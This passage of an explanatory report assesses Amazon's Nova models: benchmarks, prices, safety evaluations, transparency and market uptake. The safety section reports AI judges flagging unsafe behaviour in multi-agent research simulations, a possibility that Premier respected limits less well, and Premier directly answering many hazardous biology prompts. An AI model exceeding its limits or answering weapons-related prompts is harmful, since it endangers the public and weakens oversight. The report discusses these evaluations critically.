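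Nova Pro also did poorly on most smaller tests. AI Stats listed it 40th of 43 models on *New York Times* word-grouping puzzles, of which it solved 10.1%, and 33rd of 37 on a test of how often models make things up. Its best result was 15th of 26 in a game where models form alliances and vote each other out. It scored 4.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, an academic benchmark of questions at the limit of expert knowledge, and ranked 70th of 74, according to Codesota's *Nova Pro*.

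### Where Nova did well

Nova 2 Pro's two best results matter to companies that want to automate customer service. The first was on τ²-Bench Telecom, the phone support test, which has 114 cases such as a phone that cannot connect to mobile data. The simulated customer can also take actions, so the agent may have to talk them through changing a setting. Software then checks whether the phone works, and the agent gets no credit for a plausible explanation if it doesn't.

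*Amazon Steps Forward* reported that Nova 2 Pro solved 93% of the cases, tying for first place with xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. On IFBench, which tests instruction following with 294 prompts, Nova 2 Pro scored 79%, compared with 73% for GPT-5.1 at high reasoning and 72% for MiniMax-M2. By the formula Amazon used for its own tables, each of Nova's two scores has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the scores put Nova 2 Pro among the leaders on these tests but don't prove that it was the best.

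Nova 2 Pro's other results were much weaker. Artificial Analysis gave it scores of 24.2% on Terminal-Bench Hard, a set of 44 difficult programming and computer administration tasks, and 9.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. It solved none of the problems in CritPt, a physics test that was very hard for every model at the time. On a test of office work that compares finished documents, it was rated 480, on a scale that sets the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600.

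The two good results therefore show a strength in following set procedures, which gave companies good reason to try Nova 2 Pro for support agents but not for programming. Artificial Analysis removed both tests from its index in June 2026, which probably explains part of Nova 2 Lite's fall from 34.5 to 21.

Artificial Analysis' measurements also confirm the scores Amazon reported for Nova 2 Pro, with results within about three points of Amazon's on GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025, IFBench, τ²-Bench Telecom and MMMU-Pro. But Artificial Analysis listed a context window of 256,000 tokens for the preview, about a quarter of what Amazon had announced.

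Speed was a more lasting advantage, although Nova did not lead at launch. *Competitive Performance, Competitive Prices*, DeepLearning.AI's article on the first models, listed Nova Pro at 95 tokens a second, compared with 115 for GPT-4o, and Nova Lite at 157, compared with 189 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. In late October 2026, almost two years after its release, Nova Micro was the sixth-fastest model on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, at 294 tokens a second. It could deliver a 500-token answer in 2.5 seconds.

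### What each model cost

The table gives standard prices in dollars per million tokens. TokenCalc lists the prices of the first four models, and *Amazon Steps Forward* lists those of the Nova 2 models. The last column gives scores on version 4.0 of Artificial Analysis' index where available.

| Model | Input | Output | Index 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Micro | 0.035 | 0.14 | 10.3 |
| Nova Lite | 0.06 | 0.24 | – |
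| Nova Pro | 0.80 | 3.20 | 13 |
| Nova Premier | 2.50 | 12.50 | 19 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 0.30 | 2.50 | 18 without thinking, 34.5 at high effort |
| Nova 2 Pro (preview) | 1.25 | 10.00 | 36 at medium effort |
| Nova 2 Omni (preview) | 0.30; sound 1.00 | 2.50; images 40.00 | 28 at medium effort |
| Nova 2 Sonic | speech 3.00; text 0.33 | speech 12.00; text 2.75 | – |

Premier became poor value as soon as Nova 2 Lite appeared. Even with thinking turned off, Nova 2 Lite scored only one point less than Premier, and its input price was about an eighth of Premier's. The scores for Micro, Omni and Nova 2 Lite without thinking come from Dataconomy's *Nova Micro* (2026) and Design for Online's *Nova 2.0 Omni (medium)* and *Nova 2.0 Lite (Non-reasoning)*.

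Customers could pay less for input they sent repeatedly, such as a long set of instructions at the start of every request. For Nova 2 Lite, Amazon charged $0.03 per million tokens of repeated input, a tenth of the normal rate. Maxim AI lists prices slightly above the normal rates, at $0.33 per million tokens for input and $2.75 for output, when the model's identifier begins with "us.", which presumably keeps the request on machines in the United States.

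Canvas cost 4 cents for an image of up to 1024 × 1024 pixels and 8 cents for a larger one, while DALL-E 3 cost 4 to 12 cents per image. Reel charged 8 cents per second, or 48 cents for a six-second clip. Runway's Gen-3 Alpha cost 9.6 cents per second on its standard monthly plan, so Reel was about 17% cheaper.

### The monthly cost of answering a million emails

Suppose a shop uses a model to answer 1 million customer emails a month. Each request contains 2,000 input tokens, covering the instructions, the email and the customer's recent orders, and the reply takes 300 output tokens. With prices in dollars per million tokens, the monthly cost is:

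cost = 2,000 × input price + 300 × output price

| Model | Date of price | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Lite | December 2024 | $192 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | December 2024 | $240 |
| GPT-4o mini | December 2024 | $480 |
| Nova 2 Lite, no thinking | December 2025 | $1,350 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | December 2024 | $2,800 |
| Nova 2 Lite, 2,000 reasoning tokens per email | December 2025 | $6,350 |
| GPT-4o | December 2024 | $8,000 |
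| Nova Premier | April 2025 | $8,750 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | December 2024 | $10,500 |

Nova Lite would have saved the shop over $2,600 a month compared with Claude 3.5 Haiku, but only $48 compared with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Nova Premier cost more than GPT-4o, whose price stayed the same after Premier came out.

AWS encouraged users of the first Lite to move to Nova 2 Lite, a much better model that cost five times as much for input and ten times as much for output. With thinking switched off, the shop's bill would have risen sevenfold. A customer would have gained little from the move if the old model already answered its emails well.

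With 2,000 reasoning tokens per email, the assumption used earlier for low effort, Nova 2 Lite is almost five times as expensive as it is without thinking. At the maximum of 32,000, the shop would pay more than $81,000 a month. The customer also waits longer. According to Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, Nova 2 Lite took 4 seconds to finish a 500-token answer without thinking and 28 seconds at high effort.

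Whether thinking is worth the money depends on the task. In Artificial Analysis' tests, high-effort thinking raised Nova 2 Lite's score from 33.7% to 94.3% in competition mathematics, but only from 62% to 72.8% on the telecom support cases. The shop would probably do best to leave thinking off for routine emails and turn it on for complicated complaints.

### Was Nova's price performance "industry-leading"?

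At launch, Amazon advertised "industry-leading price performance" for Nova across a wide variety of tasks (Selman, 2024, *AWS introduced Amazon Nova, a next-generation foundation model family*). In other words, it claimed that Nova gave better results for the same money than any other company's models.

The claim was most credible for Micro and Lite. Micro was slightly cheaper than Google's smallest Gemini model, which cost $0.0375 for input and $0.15 for output, and Lite was 20% cheaper than Gemini 1.5 Flash. The open-weight Llama 3.1 8B, at $0.10 for both input and output, was cheaper than Micro only when the reply was more than about 1.6 times as long as the prompt. Simon Willison used Lite to describe tens of thousands of photos for less than $10. However, Google's models were close enough in price that slightly higher quality could have made them the better value.

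Nova Pro compared less well with its rivals. On Artificial Analysis' December 2024 chart, GPT-4o mini scored only about two points lower than Nova Pro and cost less than a fifth as much per token. Qwen2.5 72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, scored about two points higher than Nova Pro. But Nova Pro cost only about a third as much per token as GPT-4o.

Despite its lower price per token, Nova Pro could cost a company building agents as much as GPT-4o and give worse results. Running every test in version 4.0 of the index cost $200.98 with Nova Pro and $196.97 with GPT-4o, according to Artificial Analysis' *Nova Pro Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. Nova Pro produced 4.4 million output tokens, which cost about $14. If the rest of the bill was for input, it processed about 234 million input tokens, while the same calculation for GPT-4o gives 68 million. This is probably because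 an agent has to process the whole conversation again at every step, so a model that takes more steps to finish a task, or never finishes it, costs more to run. The shop in the example would not have this problem, because it sends one request per email.

Premier is the clearest counterexample to Amazon's claim. In the first half of 2026, Design for Online ranked it 179th of 378 models for intelligence, near the middle. AWS charged $2.50 per million input tokens for it, which made it cheaper than only 13% of comparable models.

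For Nova 2 Lite, Amazon narrowed the claim to price performance "in its intelligence class", which is easier to defend. Design for Online ranked the model 84th of 374 for intelligence at high effort, and its input price was lower than that of 43% of comparable models. Above-average quality at a roughly average price is good value. However, the ranking does not include the cost of the reasoning tokens that Nova 2 Lite needed to score so well.

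Nova 2 Pro was harder to justify, since its index score was barely higher than Lite's. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Nova 2.0 Pro Preview (Non-reasoning)* estimated its score without reasoning at 10, compared with a median of 16 for similarly priced non-reasoning models. Artificial Analysis described the model as somewhat expensive.

By June 2026, open-weight models had overtaken the whole Nova family. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 51.5 on version 4.0 that month, more than 15 points above Nova 2 Pro.

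Closed rivals had also become very cheap. On version 5.0 in late October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 28 at an average cost of 15 cents per task, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 25 at 9 cents. Nova 2 Lite had scored 21 on version 4.1.1. That version was probably easier, because Claude Opus 5 scored higher on it than its successor, Opus 5.5, did on version 5.0. A customer who wanted a cheap reasoning model could therefore almost certainly get better results from OpenAI or Anthropic. Nova Micro remained a reasonable choice for simple text tasks that needed very fast answers.

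## How were Nova's risks tested, and how much did Amazon disclose?

Amazon published safety evaluations of Premier and Nova 2 Lite and concluded that both were safe to release. Outside evaluators agreed about the risks they reviewed, though one found that Premier answered many questions it should have refused. Amazon disclosed a fair amount about its tests and safeguards, but very little about the data and computing power used to build the models.

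### The Frontier Model Safety Framework

Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework, a policy for deciding whether a new model is safe enough to release, in February 2025, at the time of the AI summit in Paris. Twelve AI companies had published such policies by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR also gave Amazon feedback on its framework.

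The policy centres on critical capability thresholds, which describe abilities that could cause severe public harm if someone misused them. Amazon set three:

- Weapons: the model can instruct a non-expert well enough for that person to reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Cyberattacks: the model enables a moderately skilled person to discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them.
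- Automated AI research: the model can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of models that pose severe risks.

For the first two, help from the model counts only if it goes beyond what people can get from public research and tools, such as internet search. Researchers call this extra help uplift. They measure it by giving the same task to two groups of people, one with the model and one without, and comparing the results.

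Amazon promised to test each frontier model's maximum abilities before release. If a model reaches a threshold, Amazon will not release it until the company has added appropriate safeguards, such as filters on prompts and answers, and tested whether they work. Senior executives review the results and decide whether to release the model. Amazon also promised to revisit the framework at least once a year.

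Amazon's promise not to release an unprotected model is clear, but applying it takes a lot of judgement. Amazon did not define any threshold by a test score, and its own executives decide which safeguards are appropriate. The thresholds are also high. A model that did most of a research team's work would not reach the third, which requires full automation.

### How Amazon tested Premier

Amazon published its full evaluation of Premier in July 2025, more than two months after the model's launch. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) combined automated benchmarks with tests by human experts. Premier scored slightly higher than Pro on questions about hazardous biology and chemistry and was clearly better at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Such knowledge has many harmless uses, so these scores are only an early sign of possible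 risk.

The most worrying result came from Nemesys Insights, an outside company. It gave Premier 120 biology prompts, and three experts graded each answer. Premier refused 17% of the prompts outright, partly deflected 18% and answered the other 65%, or 78 prompts, directly. Experts had marked 44 of those 78 as prompts Premier definitely should not answer, and those 44 made up 61% of all the prompts with that mark. Premier's direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness.

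Nemesys concluded that Premier routinely showed an ability "necessary but not sufficient" to reach the threshold for biological weapons. This is compatible with Amazon's judgment that Premier was safe to release, because building a weapon takes much more than accurate answers. But the study had no comparison group working without Premier, so it did not measure uplift, which the threshold depends on. Nemesys described the analysis as limited and exploratory.

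To test the risk of cyberattacks, Amazon used security questions and 40 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a prepared system and find hidden text. Premier did better than Pro on the questions but not on the challenges. Amazon's own security teams then tried to get Premier to help write malware and find unknown vulnerabilities, and judged it to be below the threshold. Amazon named no outside reviewer for this part.

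Amazon attributed several of Premier's failures in the challenges to its safety training and filters. If that is right, the challenges partly measured how well Amazon had restrained Premier, whereas the framework calls for finding a model's maximum abilities. Someone who got around the filters or stole the model might therefore be able to do more with it than the tests suggest.

METR reviewed the tests of automated research. It examined transcripts of six engineering tasks, such as repairing a damaged language model, and found that every solution was either broken or much worse than the reference solution. It concluded that Premier had not reached the threshold. But METR also raised the issue that filters had been active in some of the other tests it reviewed, and it recommended repeating certain ones without them.

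Those other tests were 100 simulations in which several copies of a model worked on a research goal, in scenarios another AI had designed to provoke unsafe behaviour. AI judges flagged behaviour for review in 56% of the scenarios with Premier and 33% with Pro. Amazon said that none of it crossed a threshold, and that Premier was flagged more often because it could handle more complex interactions. Premier may also have been worse at respecting limits, and Amazon published nothing that would help distinguish between the two explanations.

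### What the Nova 2 report added

*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger study of weapons risks, in which Nemesys tested uplift with nearly 800 participants across all four kinds of weapon. The study placed Nova 2 Lite below the threshold overall, but found that the model meaningfully improved the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and its monitoring of related topics.

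Amazon deserves credit for acting on a problem that was below its threshold, and for reporting it. But it did not publish the size of the uplift, the number of participants who worked without the model, or results from a new test with the stronger filters. It also concluded that Lite "does not enable material uplift for weaponization". That conclusion fits the radiological finding only if "material" means enough to reach the threshold.

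The report also contains benchmark scores for three Nova models, given here in percent. Those for Lite are its best results at any of the three effort levels:

| Test | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 82 | 84 | 82 |
| Hazardous chemistry, multiple choice | 63 | 66 | 71 |
| Correcting laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 34 | 48 | 49 |
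| Correcting laboratory procedures (BioLP-Bench) | 11 | 23 | 24 |
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 15 | 30 | 29 |

Lite roughly matched Premier. Both outscored expert virologists on the virology test, where the experts average 22.1% even with internet access. The test covers only written questions, so the scores don't show that either model could replace a virologist in a laboratory.

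Amazon reported that Lite improved on Pro by 7.5% on the capture-the-flag challenges, mostly on the easy ones. If Amazon meant percentage points, that is three of the 40 challenges. Amazon also tested Lite on simulated company networks, first on its own and then with human help, and found only a marginal improvement.

METR again concluded that Lite was below the threshold for automated research. It relied mainly on transcripts and scores from Amazon, along with information to help rule out that the tests had badly underestimated the model. Its statement was therefore an expert review of Amazon's tests, and it covered only one of the three risks. Amazon wrote more broadly that external reviewers agreed Lite was "safe for public release", but it again named no outside reviewer for cyberattacks.

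Amazon promised similar reports on other Nova models once they became generally available. Nova 2 Pro and Omni apparently stayed in preview, so this promise did not require reports on them, even though Forge subscribers could use both. Amazon said the results for Lite were also indicative for Nova Act, but they are weaker evidence for Act because its version of Lite had extra training.

### Amazon's score for transparency

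The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates companies on how much they disclose about their leading models. The December 2025 edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 items worth one point each. Amazon submitted answers about Nova Premier. Two researchers scored every item independently, and the companies could respond before the scores became final.

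AIgazine's *IBM hits 95 on AI transparency index while industry average drops* lists Amazon sixth on the index, with a score of 39. The average was 41, but IBM's 95 raised it considerably. OpenAI, in the middle of the ranking, scored 35.

Amazon had scored 12 in 2023 and 41 in 2024. The small drop in 2025 is weak evidence that Amazon became less open, because the researchers kept only nine of the 100 items unchanged and made several others stricter. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reported that the average score fell by 17 points that year, so Amazon's score fell less than most companies' did.

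Its results varied greatly by subject. The table shows the share of available points in some of the areas:

| Area | Amazon | Average of 13 companies |
|---|---|---|
| How the company acquired its data | 17% | 31% |
| Size and composition of the data | 0% | 15% |
| Computing power and environmental impact | 11% | 26% |
| Basic information about the model | 0% | 38% |
| Risks | 40% | 32% |
| Safeguards built into the model | 60% | 37% |
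| Safeguards for customers' applications | 100% | 75% |

Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* contains Amazon's answers and the reasons for each score. Amazon said it did not disclose how much data it had used to train Premier, and listed the models' context windows instead. It named the *New York Times* as a source of licensed text but did not make clear whether there were others. Amazon also gave no figures for chips, energy use, carbon emissions or water use. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) counted it among ten companies that disclosed nothing about environmental impact.

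Amazon also did not say how much its training data overlapped with the benchmarks it used. A model trained on a test's questions can score well from memory. None of the 13 companies disclosed this overlap, so the same doubt applies to the scores of Nova's rivals.

Amazon earned points for publishing its risk thresholds and describing Premier's training stages, which match those of the earlier text models. It also earned a point for naming its outside evaluators. Besides Nemesys and METR, these included Deloitte, which assessed knowledge related to biological weapons, and Gomes Group, which looked for weaknesses involving chemical names. Amazon's published evaluation of Premier included no results from Deloitte or Gomes Group.

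Amazon said it paid its evaluators, including METR and Nemesys. Nemesys still reported unwelcome results about both models. But Amazon lost a point because it did not disclose the terms of the work, such as who controlled publication. Readers therefore cannot tell whether an evaluator could have published a finding against Amazon's wishes.

The score measures how open a company is, not how safe its models are. Amazon earned one point for stating that it did not coordinate evaluations with governments or AI safety institutes, and another because users could see Premier's reasoning steps. Amazon later hid these steps in Nova 2 Lite, so it might have lost that point if the researchers had scored the newer model.

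Amazon reported that its models responded safely to over 90% of 2,400 harmful prompts, so up to about 240 answers could have been unsafe. Amazon did not earn the point for reporting risk evaluations because it published no figures for fairness, robustness or privacy, three of the five kinds of risk it had listed.

### The missing training-data summary

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content, for which the European Commission provides a template. The summary is meant to help copyright holders and others find out whether a developer may have used their material. The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. For models already on the EU market by then, companies have until August 2027. The later deadline applied to Premier and the other first-generation models, but not to Nova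 2 Lite, which was released in December 2025.

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, looks for these summaries and grades how clear, complete and useful they are. In August 2026, the lab reported on its Amazon Nova 2 page that it could not find a public summary. The lab may have missed one, or Amazon may have published one since. But a newspaper or an author would probably not have found a summary that specialists could not find more than eight months after the launch.

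The summary would have filled some of the largest gaps in Amazon's answers to the index. The lab's grading covers public and private datasets, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data, and Amazon had given few details about any of them.

### Amazon's account to the OECD

Amazon presented itself as considerably more open in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report*, which the OECD published in November 2025. In this questionnaire about the Nova models, Amazon explained how it tests for risks and filters prompts and answers. It said it provided "comprehensive documentation" and gave the Premier evaluation as an example.

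The description is fair for safeguards, where Amazon also did well in the index, but much too generous for training data. Amazon gave the OECD the same broad categories of data as in its first technical report, again without amounts.

Amazon also described the work of Nemesys and METR as "independent verification". The term fits Nemesys's study with 800 participants better than it fits METR's reviews, which relied on tests Amazon had run.

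In the same OECD report, Amazon said it worked with government bodies, including the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It told the Stanford researchers that it coordinated no evaluations with governments. Both statements can be true, because a company can join working groups without letting officials test its models.

The OECD also asked in its questionnaire how Amazon protects copyrighted content. Amazon said it supported the rights of content creators, but its only specific example was its copyright indemnity for Nova customers, which does not help authors find out whether Amazon trained the model on their books.

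## Who used Nova, and how did the market receive it?

Amazon reported more than 50,000 Nova customers in October 2026, and some well-known companies said the models worked well for them. But independent data from 2025 and 2026 suggest that Nova had only a small market share. On Amazon's earnings call in July 2026, an analyst was still asking whether the company needed a leading model of its own.

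### What a count of 50,000 customers leaves out

In its first-quarter 2025 results, Amazon listed companies that were starting to use Nova, including the catering service ezCater, the job site Jobcase and the homebuilder Lennar. In December 2025, Amazon wrote that tens of thousands of companies were using Nova. Amazon reported more than 50,000 customers in its guide to Nova, updated on 22 October 2026.

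Nova's growth between the last two counts is hard to measure. "Tens of thousands" could mean 20,000 or 60,000, and Amazon switched from counting companies to counting customers, who may include individual developers. Amazon first published the guide in July 2026, so the figure may also include customers who only used Canvas, Reel or Premier, all due to close in September.

Amazon did not say how much use makes someone a customer. Bedrock charges by the token and requires no commitment, so a developer who tried Nova once for less than a cent might count the same as a bank that sends it ten million requests a day.

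The customer count is also a poor guide to revenue. In the earlier example, a shop paid $192 a month to answer a million emails with Nova Lite, or $8,750 with Premier. Nova would bring in about $115 million a year if all 50,000 customers had the smaller bill and $5.25 billion if they all had the larger one. In early 2026, Amazon put the annual revenue rate of AWS's whole AI business at over $15 billion, so Nova could account for less than 1% of that business or about a third of it.

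Anthropic had reported that tens of thousands of companies used Claude on Bedrock a year before Amazon reported tens of thousands for Nova. The two models may have had similar numbers of Bedrock customers but earned very different amounts.

### Reddit, Hertz and other named customers

Most of the detailed customer stories come from Amazon's December 2025 announcement. Amazon chose which customers to include, and none of the stories compares Nova with a rival model.

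Reddit used Forge to build a content moderation model, which finds posts that break the site's rules. Chris Slowe, Reddit's chief technology officer, said the company was replacing several models with a "single, more accurate solution". This is a sensible use of Forge, because moderation depends on a site's own slang and rules, and one model is easier to maintain than several. But Slowe gave no figures for how many harmful posts the model caught or how many harmless ones it removed. He was comparing it with Reddit's older, specialised models, so it is also unclear whether a customised open-weight model would have done as well.

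The car rental company Hertz used Act to test its booking website. The agent clicked through the site as a customer would, to find faults before each new version went live. Amazon reported that Hertz delivered software five times as fast and that work that had taken weeks now took hours. If faster testing was the only change, testing must previously have taken at least 80% of the total time, since the rest of the work would have taken as long as before. That is possible, but Hertz may also have changed other things.

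Sola Systems, a startup that automates office work, added Act to a service that ran hundreds of thousands of workflows a month for its clients, including reconciling payments and updating medical records. This is the only one of these stories with a figure for volume, which suggests serious use. But Amazon did not report how often Sola's workflows failed or who corrected them, which matters a great deal for medical records.

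The password manager 1Password used Act to log people in to hundreds of websites from a single prompt. Amazon said this took fewer manual steps but again gave no figures.

Amazon named other customers without describing their results. Cisco, Siemens, Sumo Logic and Trellix were using Nova 2 models for tasks such as detecting security threats and understanding video. Forge's early customers also included Booking.com, Sony and Nimbus Therapeutics. Amazon published these names on the day it launched the products, so the companies must have had early access, and it is unclear from the list whether they remained customers. At the reported price of $100,000 a year, subscriptions for the seven Forge customers Amazon named would have come to $700,000 a year, though Forge customers also paid to train and run their models.

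### Where Amazon used Nova itself

Amazon's own teams could choose between Nova and other companies' models. Prasad told Goldman in December 2024 that Nova was available to every team, including the one building the new Alexa. Jassy had acknowledged in his keynote that many of Amazon's developers were using Claude.

Prime Video and Amazon's advertising business, whose video needs were described earlier, were early users. Amazon also built parts of the first Sonic model into Alexa+, but it is unclear how much of Alexa+ ran on Nova. In his prepared remarks to investors in July 2025, Jassy said that millions of customers had access to the assistant, but he did not name the models behind it. Amazon's October 2026 guide listed shopping as one of the purposes of the company's AI, but did not name a shopping feature that used Nova.

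The most detailed internal example is Amazon Leo, the company's satellite internet business, which used Act to test its websites and apps before launch. Employees described each test in ordinary language, and Act carried out thousands of them. Amazon said this approach cut weeks of engineering work to minutes and ran three times faster, with "zero AI costs after initial runs". Presumably Act worked out the steps once and saved them as an ordinary program that could repeat the test without calling the model. If so, a successful use of Act might generate very few tokens, and measures of token use would understate its value.

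In AWS's video search example, a distilled Nova Micro replaced Claude Haiku. Amazon does not seem to have published how it divided its internal AI work among Nova, Claude and other models, so it is unclear how typical this was.

### "Second most popular" on Bedrock

Jassy made Amazon's strongest claim about Nova's popularity on 31 July 2025. According to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q2 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), he told investors that Nova had become the second most popular foundation model in Bedrock. In the same part of the call, he said Anthropic's Claude 4 was the fastest-growing model Bedrock had ever had.

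Jassy did not say whether he was ranking models by customers, requests, tokens or spending. The measure matters a great deal for a cheap model because, at the prices compared earlier, Nova Lite could answer ten times as many emails as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and still bring in less than a fifth as much money. Jassy also spoke of Nova as one model, although it was a family of models.

Second place was still an achievement if it put Nova ahead of the Llama and Mistral models, which had been on Bedrock longer. But Nova did not compete with GPT or Gemini on Bedrock.

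Amazon's later figures covered Bedrock as a whole. In October 2025, management said the service could eventually become as large as EC2, AWS's computing rental business, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). In the first quarter of 2026, customer spending on Bedrock rose 170% from the previous quarter, and the service processed more tokens than in all earlier years combined. Those totals include Claude and every other model on Bedrock, so they could have grown that fast even if Nova's use barely changed.

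### Surveys and usage data

The most detailed independent estimate of spending comes from the investment firm Menlo Ventures. Its report *2025* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) is based on a November 2025 survey of 495 people responsible for AI decisions at US companies, who reported what share of their AI work used each model. Menlo weighted the answers by the size of each company's use and checked the results against published financial figures. It estimated that Anthropic received 40% of companies' spending on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Menlo did not name Amazon, and attributed the remaining 12% to Llama, Cohere, Mistral and a "long tail of smaller providers".

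If these shares apply to the $12.5 billion that Menlo estimated companies spent on access to models in 2025, developers outside the top three received 12% of it, or about $1.5 billion. Nova's part of this was probably small, because Menlo also estimated that open-weight models, which did not include Nova, had 11% of the market. If most of that 11% came from developers such as Meta and Mistral, very little of the 12% was left for Nova and the other closed models from outside the top three. The exact amount is uncertain, since some open-weight models came from OpenAI and Google, and a survey of this size cannot measure a share of 1% or 2% precisely.

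Menlo had invested in Anthropic, which is a reason to be cautious about Anthropic's lead. It is a weaker reason to doubt that Amazon was far behind, because Menlo had no obvious interest in understating Nova's use. The method could have affected Nova's result more directly, because the survey covered only US companies and Menlo's spending total left out what companies paid cloud providers such as AWS for running models. Menlo did not explain how it treated Nova, which AWS both owned and ran.

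Other data give very different shares for the leading companies. Langfuse (2025), which sells software for monitoring AI applications, put OpenAI at 55.3%, Google at 13.1% and Anthropic at 7.3% in September 2025. It grouped the rest as "Other", whose share had risen from 10.0% to 24.3% in a year. Nova is one of dozens of models that may have contributed to that increase.

OpenRouter sells access to hundreds of models through one account and publishes how much its customers use them. In the week beginning 19 October 2026, DeepSeek received 26.5% of the text requests on OpenRouter, and Tencent was ninth with 1.8%. Amazon was not among the nine developers listed, so its share must have been 1.8% or less.

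The table compares the four sources, including an earlier estimate from Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025). The last column is an upper limit, based on the share left after subtracting the shares of the developers each source named.

| What the source measured | Anthropic | OpenAI | Highest possible share for Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' use of models, mid-2025 | 32% | 25% | 14% |
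| Use in a monitoring company's data, September 2025 | 7.3% | 55.3% | 24.3% |
| US companies' estimated spending, late 2025 | 40% | 27% | 12% |
| Requests through OpenRouter, October 2026 | 5.5% | 18.5% | 1.8% |

Anthropic's share ranges from 5.5% to 40%, so these figures depend heavily on whose use each source measured and how. The low limit for Amazon on OpenRouter is a poor estimate of its share among large companies, which would normally call Nova directly through Bedrock. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* warns that its data do not cover a developer's own service.

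OpenRouter's data are more informative about independent developers, who can easily switch between models there. According to OpenRouter, they could use Nova 2 Lite at Amazon's normal price, and for a time Amazon also offered a free version. No Amazon model was among the ten most used on OpenRouter in September or October 2026. Two of the ten in late October were free models from MiniMax and Nvidia, so developers there were clearly willing to use free models, but they did not choose Amazon's in large numbers.

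### Did a low price bring more use?

Amazon had promoted Nova mainly on price, but a larger study of OpenRouter's data suggests that this was a weak way to attract customers. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), written by staff at OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens. The records showed which model each customer used, how many tokens it processed and what they cost, but not the text itself. Most of the study's comparisons of models and prices covered November 2024 to November 2025.

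They found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. This corresponds roughly to:

relative use = (relative price)^−e, with e between 0.05 and 0.07

Amazon had advertised its first Nova text models as at least 75% cheaper than the best models in their classes on Bedrock. By this formula, a model at a quarter of the price would get only 7% to 10% more use. In an extreme case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about 55 times as much as IBM's Granite 4.0 Micro, which was priced at less than 4 cents per million tokens, but received roughly 8,000 times as much use.

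The formula probably understates the effect of a discount, because it compares different models and the cheap ones are often worse. Cutting a model's price without making it worse could attract many more customers. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cost about 15 cents per million tokens and was used nearly as much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Aubakirova and colleagues concluded that a cheap model also has to be capable enough and different enough from the alternatives. Their breakdown of how customers used the major developers' models covered Anthropic, Google, xAI, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen, but not Amazon.

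### Press and analysts, 2024 to mid-2026

Early reactions to Nova's launch in December 2024 were fairly hopeful. AFP called it Amazon's "boldest move yet" to compete in generative AI. Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, thought Nova fitted AWS's usual strategy of offering many options at low prices. Goldman reported that Thompson saw Nova as a bet that AI would become so common that it "won't, in the end, be special at all". Buyers would then treat models as interchangeable and choose mainly on price, which would suit Amazon well.

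A year later, the market had not developed that way. Menlo estimated that Anthropic's share of companies' spending rose from 24% to 40% during 2025, although Claude was among the more expensive models. Customers evidently still saw important differences between models, at least for demanding work such as programming.

Investors were also unconvinced, despite Nova's reported popularity. On Amazon's July 2025 earnings call, Jassy called Nova the second most popular model on Bedrock. *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy unleashed a meticulous 8-minute defense of AWS' standing* (Del Rey, 2025) describes how Amazon's share price was already falling before Morgan Stanley analyst Brian Nowak questioned Jassy about AI, even though the company had reported better results than expected. The concern was AWS's position in AI as a whole, so the fall can't be attributed to Nova alone.

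The press was more reserved about Nova 2 in December 2025. Axios' *Amazon debuts Nova Forge and next-gen chips* (2025) presented the launch as Amazon's attempt to be more than a low-cost host for other companies' models. TMTPost's *Amazon Launches New Nova Models, Pioneers 'Open Training' with Nova Forge* found the new prices and performance competitive, but noted that Amazon had struggled in a crowded AI market.

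DeepLearning.AI's review, *Amazon Steps Forward*, was among the most favourable. It disclosed that Andrew Ng, who founded DeepLearning.AI, sat on Amazon's board of directors, which gave readers good reason to want a second opinion. Independent test scores supported much of the review's praise for Nova 2 Pro.

By June 2026, Amazon had accepted part of the criticism. Peter DeSantis, the executive in charge of its models and chips, told CNBC that Amazon's models "haven't been at the very frontier" for the largest and most demanding jobs. According to The Next Web's *Amazon admits its AI models lag behind OpenAI and Anthropic*, the market had long suspected this. DeSantis hoped Amazon would be "in the conversation about leading models" within a year.

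Analysts returned to the subject on the July earnings call. The first question was whether Amazon needed a leading model of its own when Bedrock already offered several companies' models, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Puts AI Agents to Work as Sales Top $200 Billion*. AWS continued to promote a choice of models. In Haranas's (2026) *AWS Rejects AI Model Monopoly, Backs OpenAI And Anthropic Models*, its head of partner sales, Ruba Borno, said in October that no single model suited every customer, much as Jassy had said when he launched Nova.

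### What developers found

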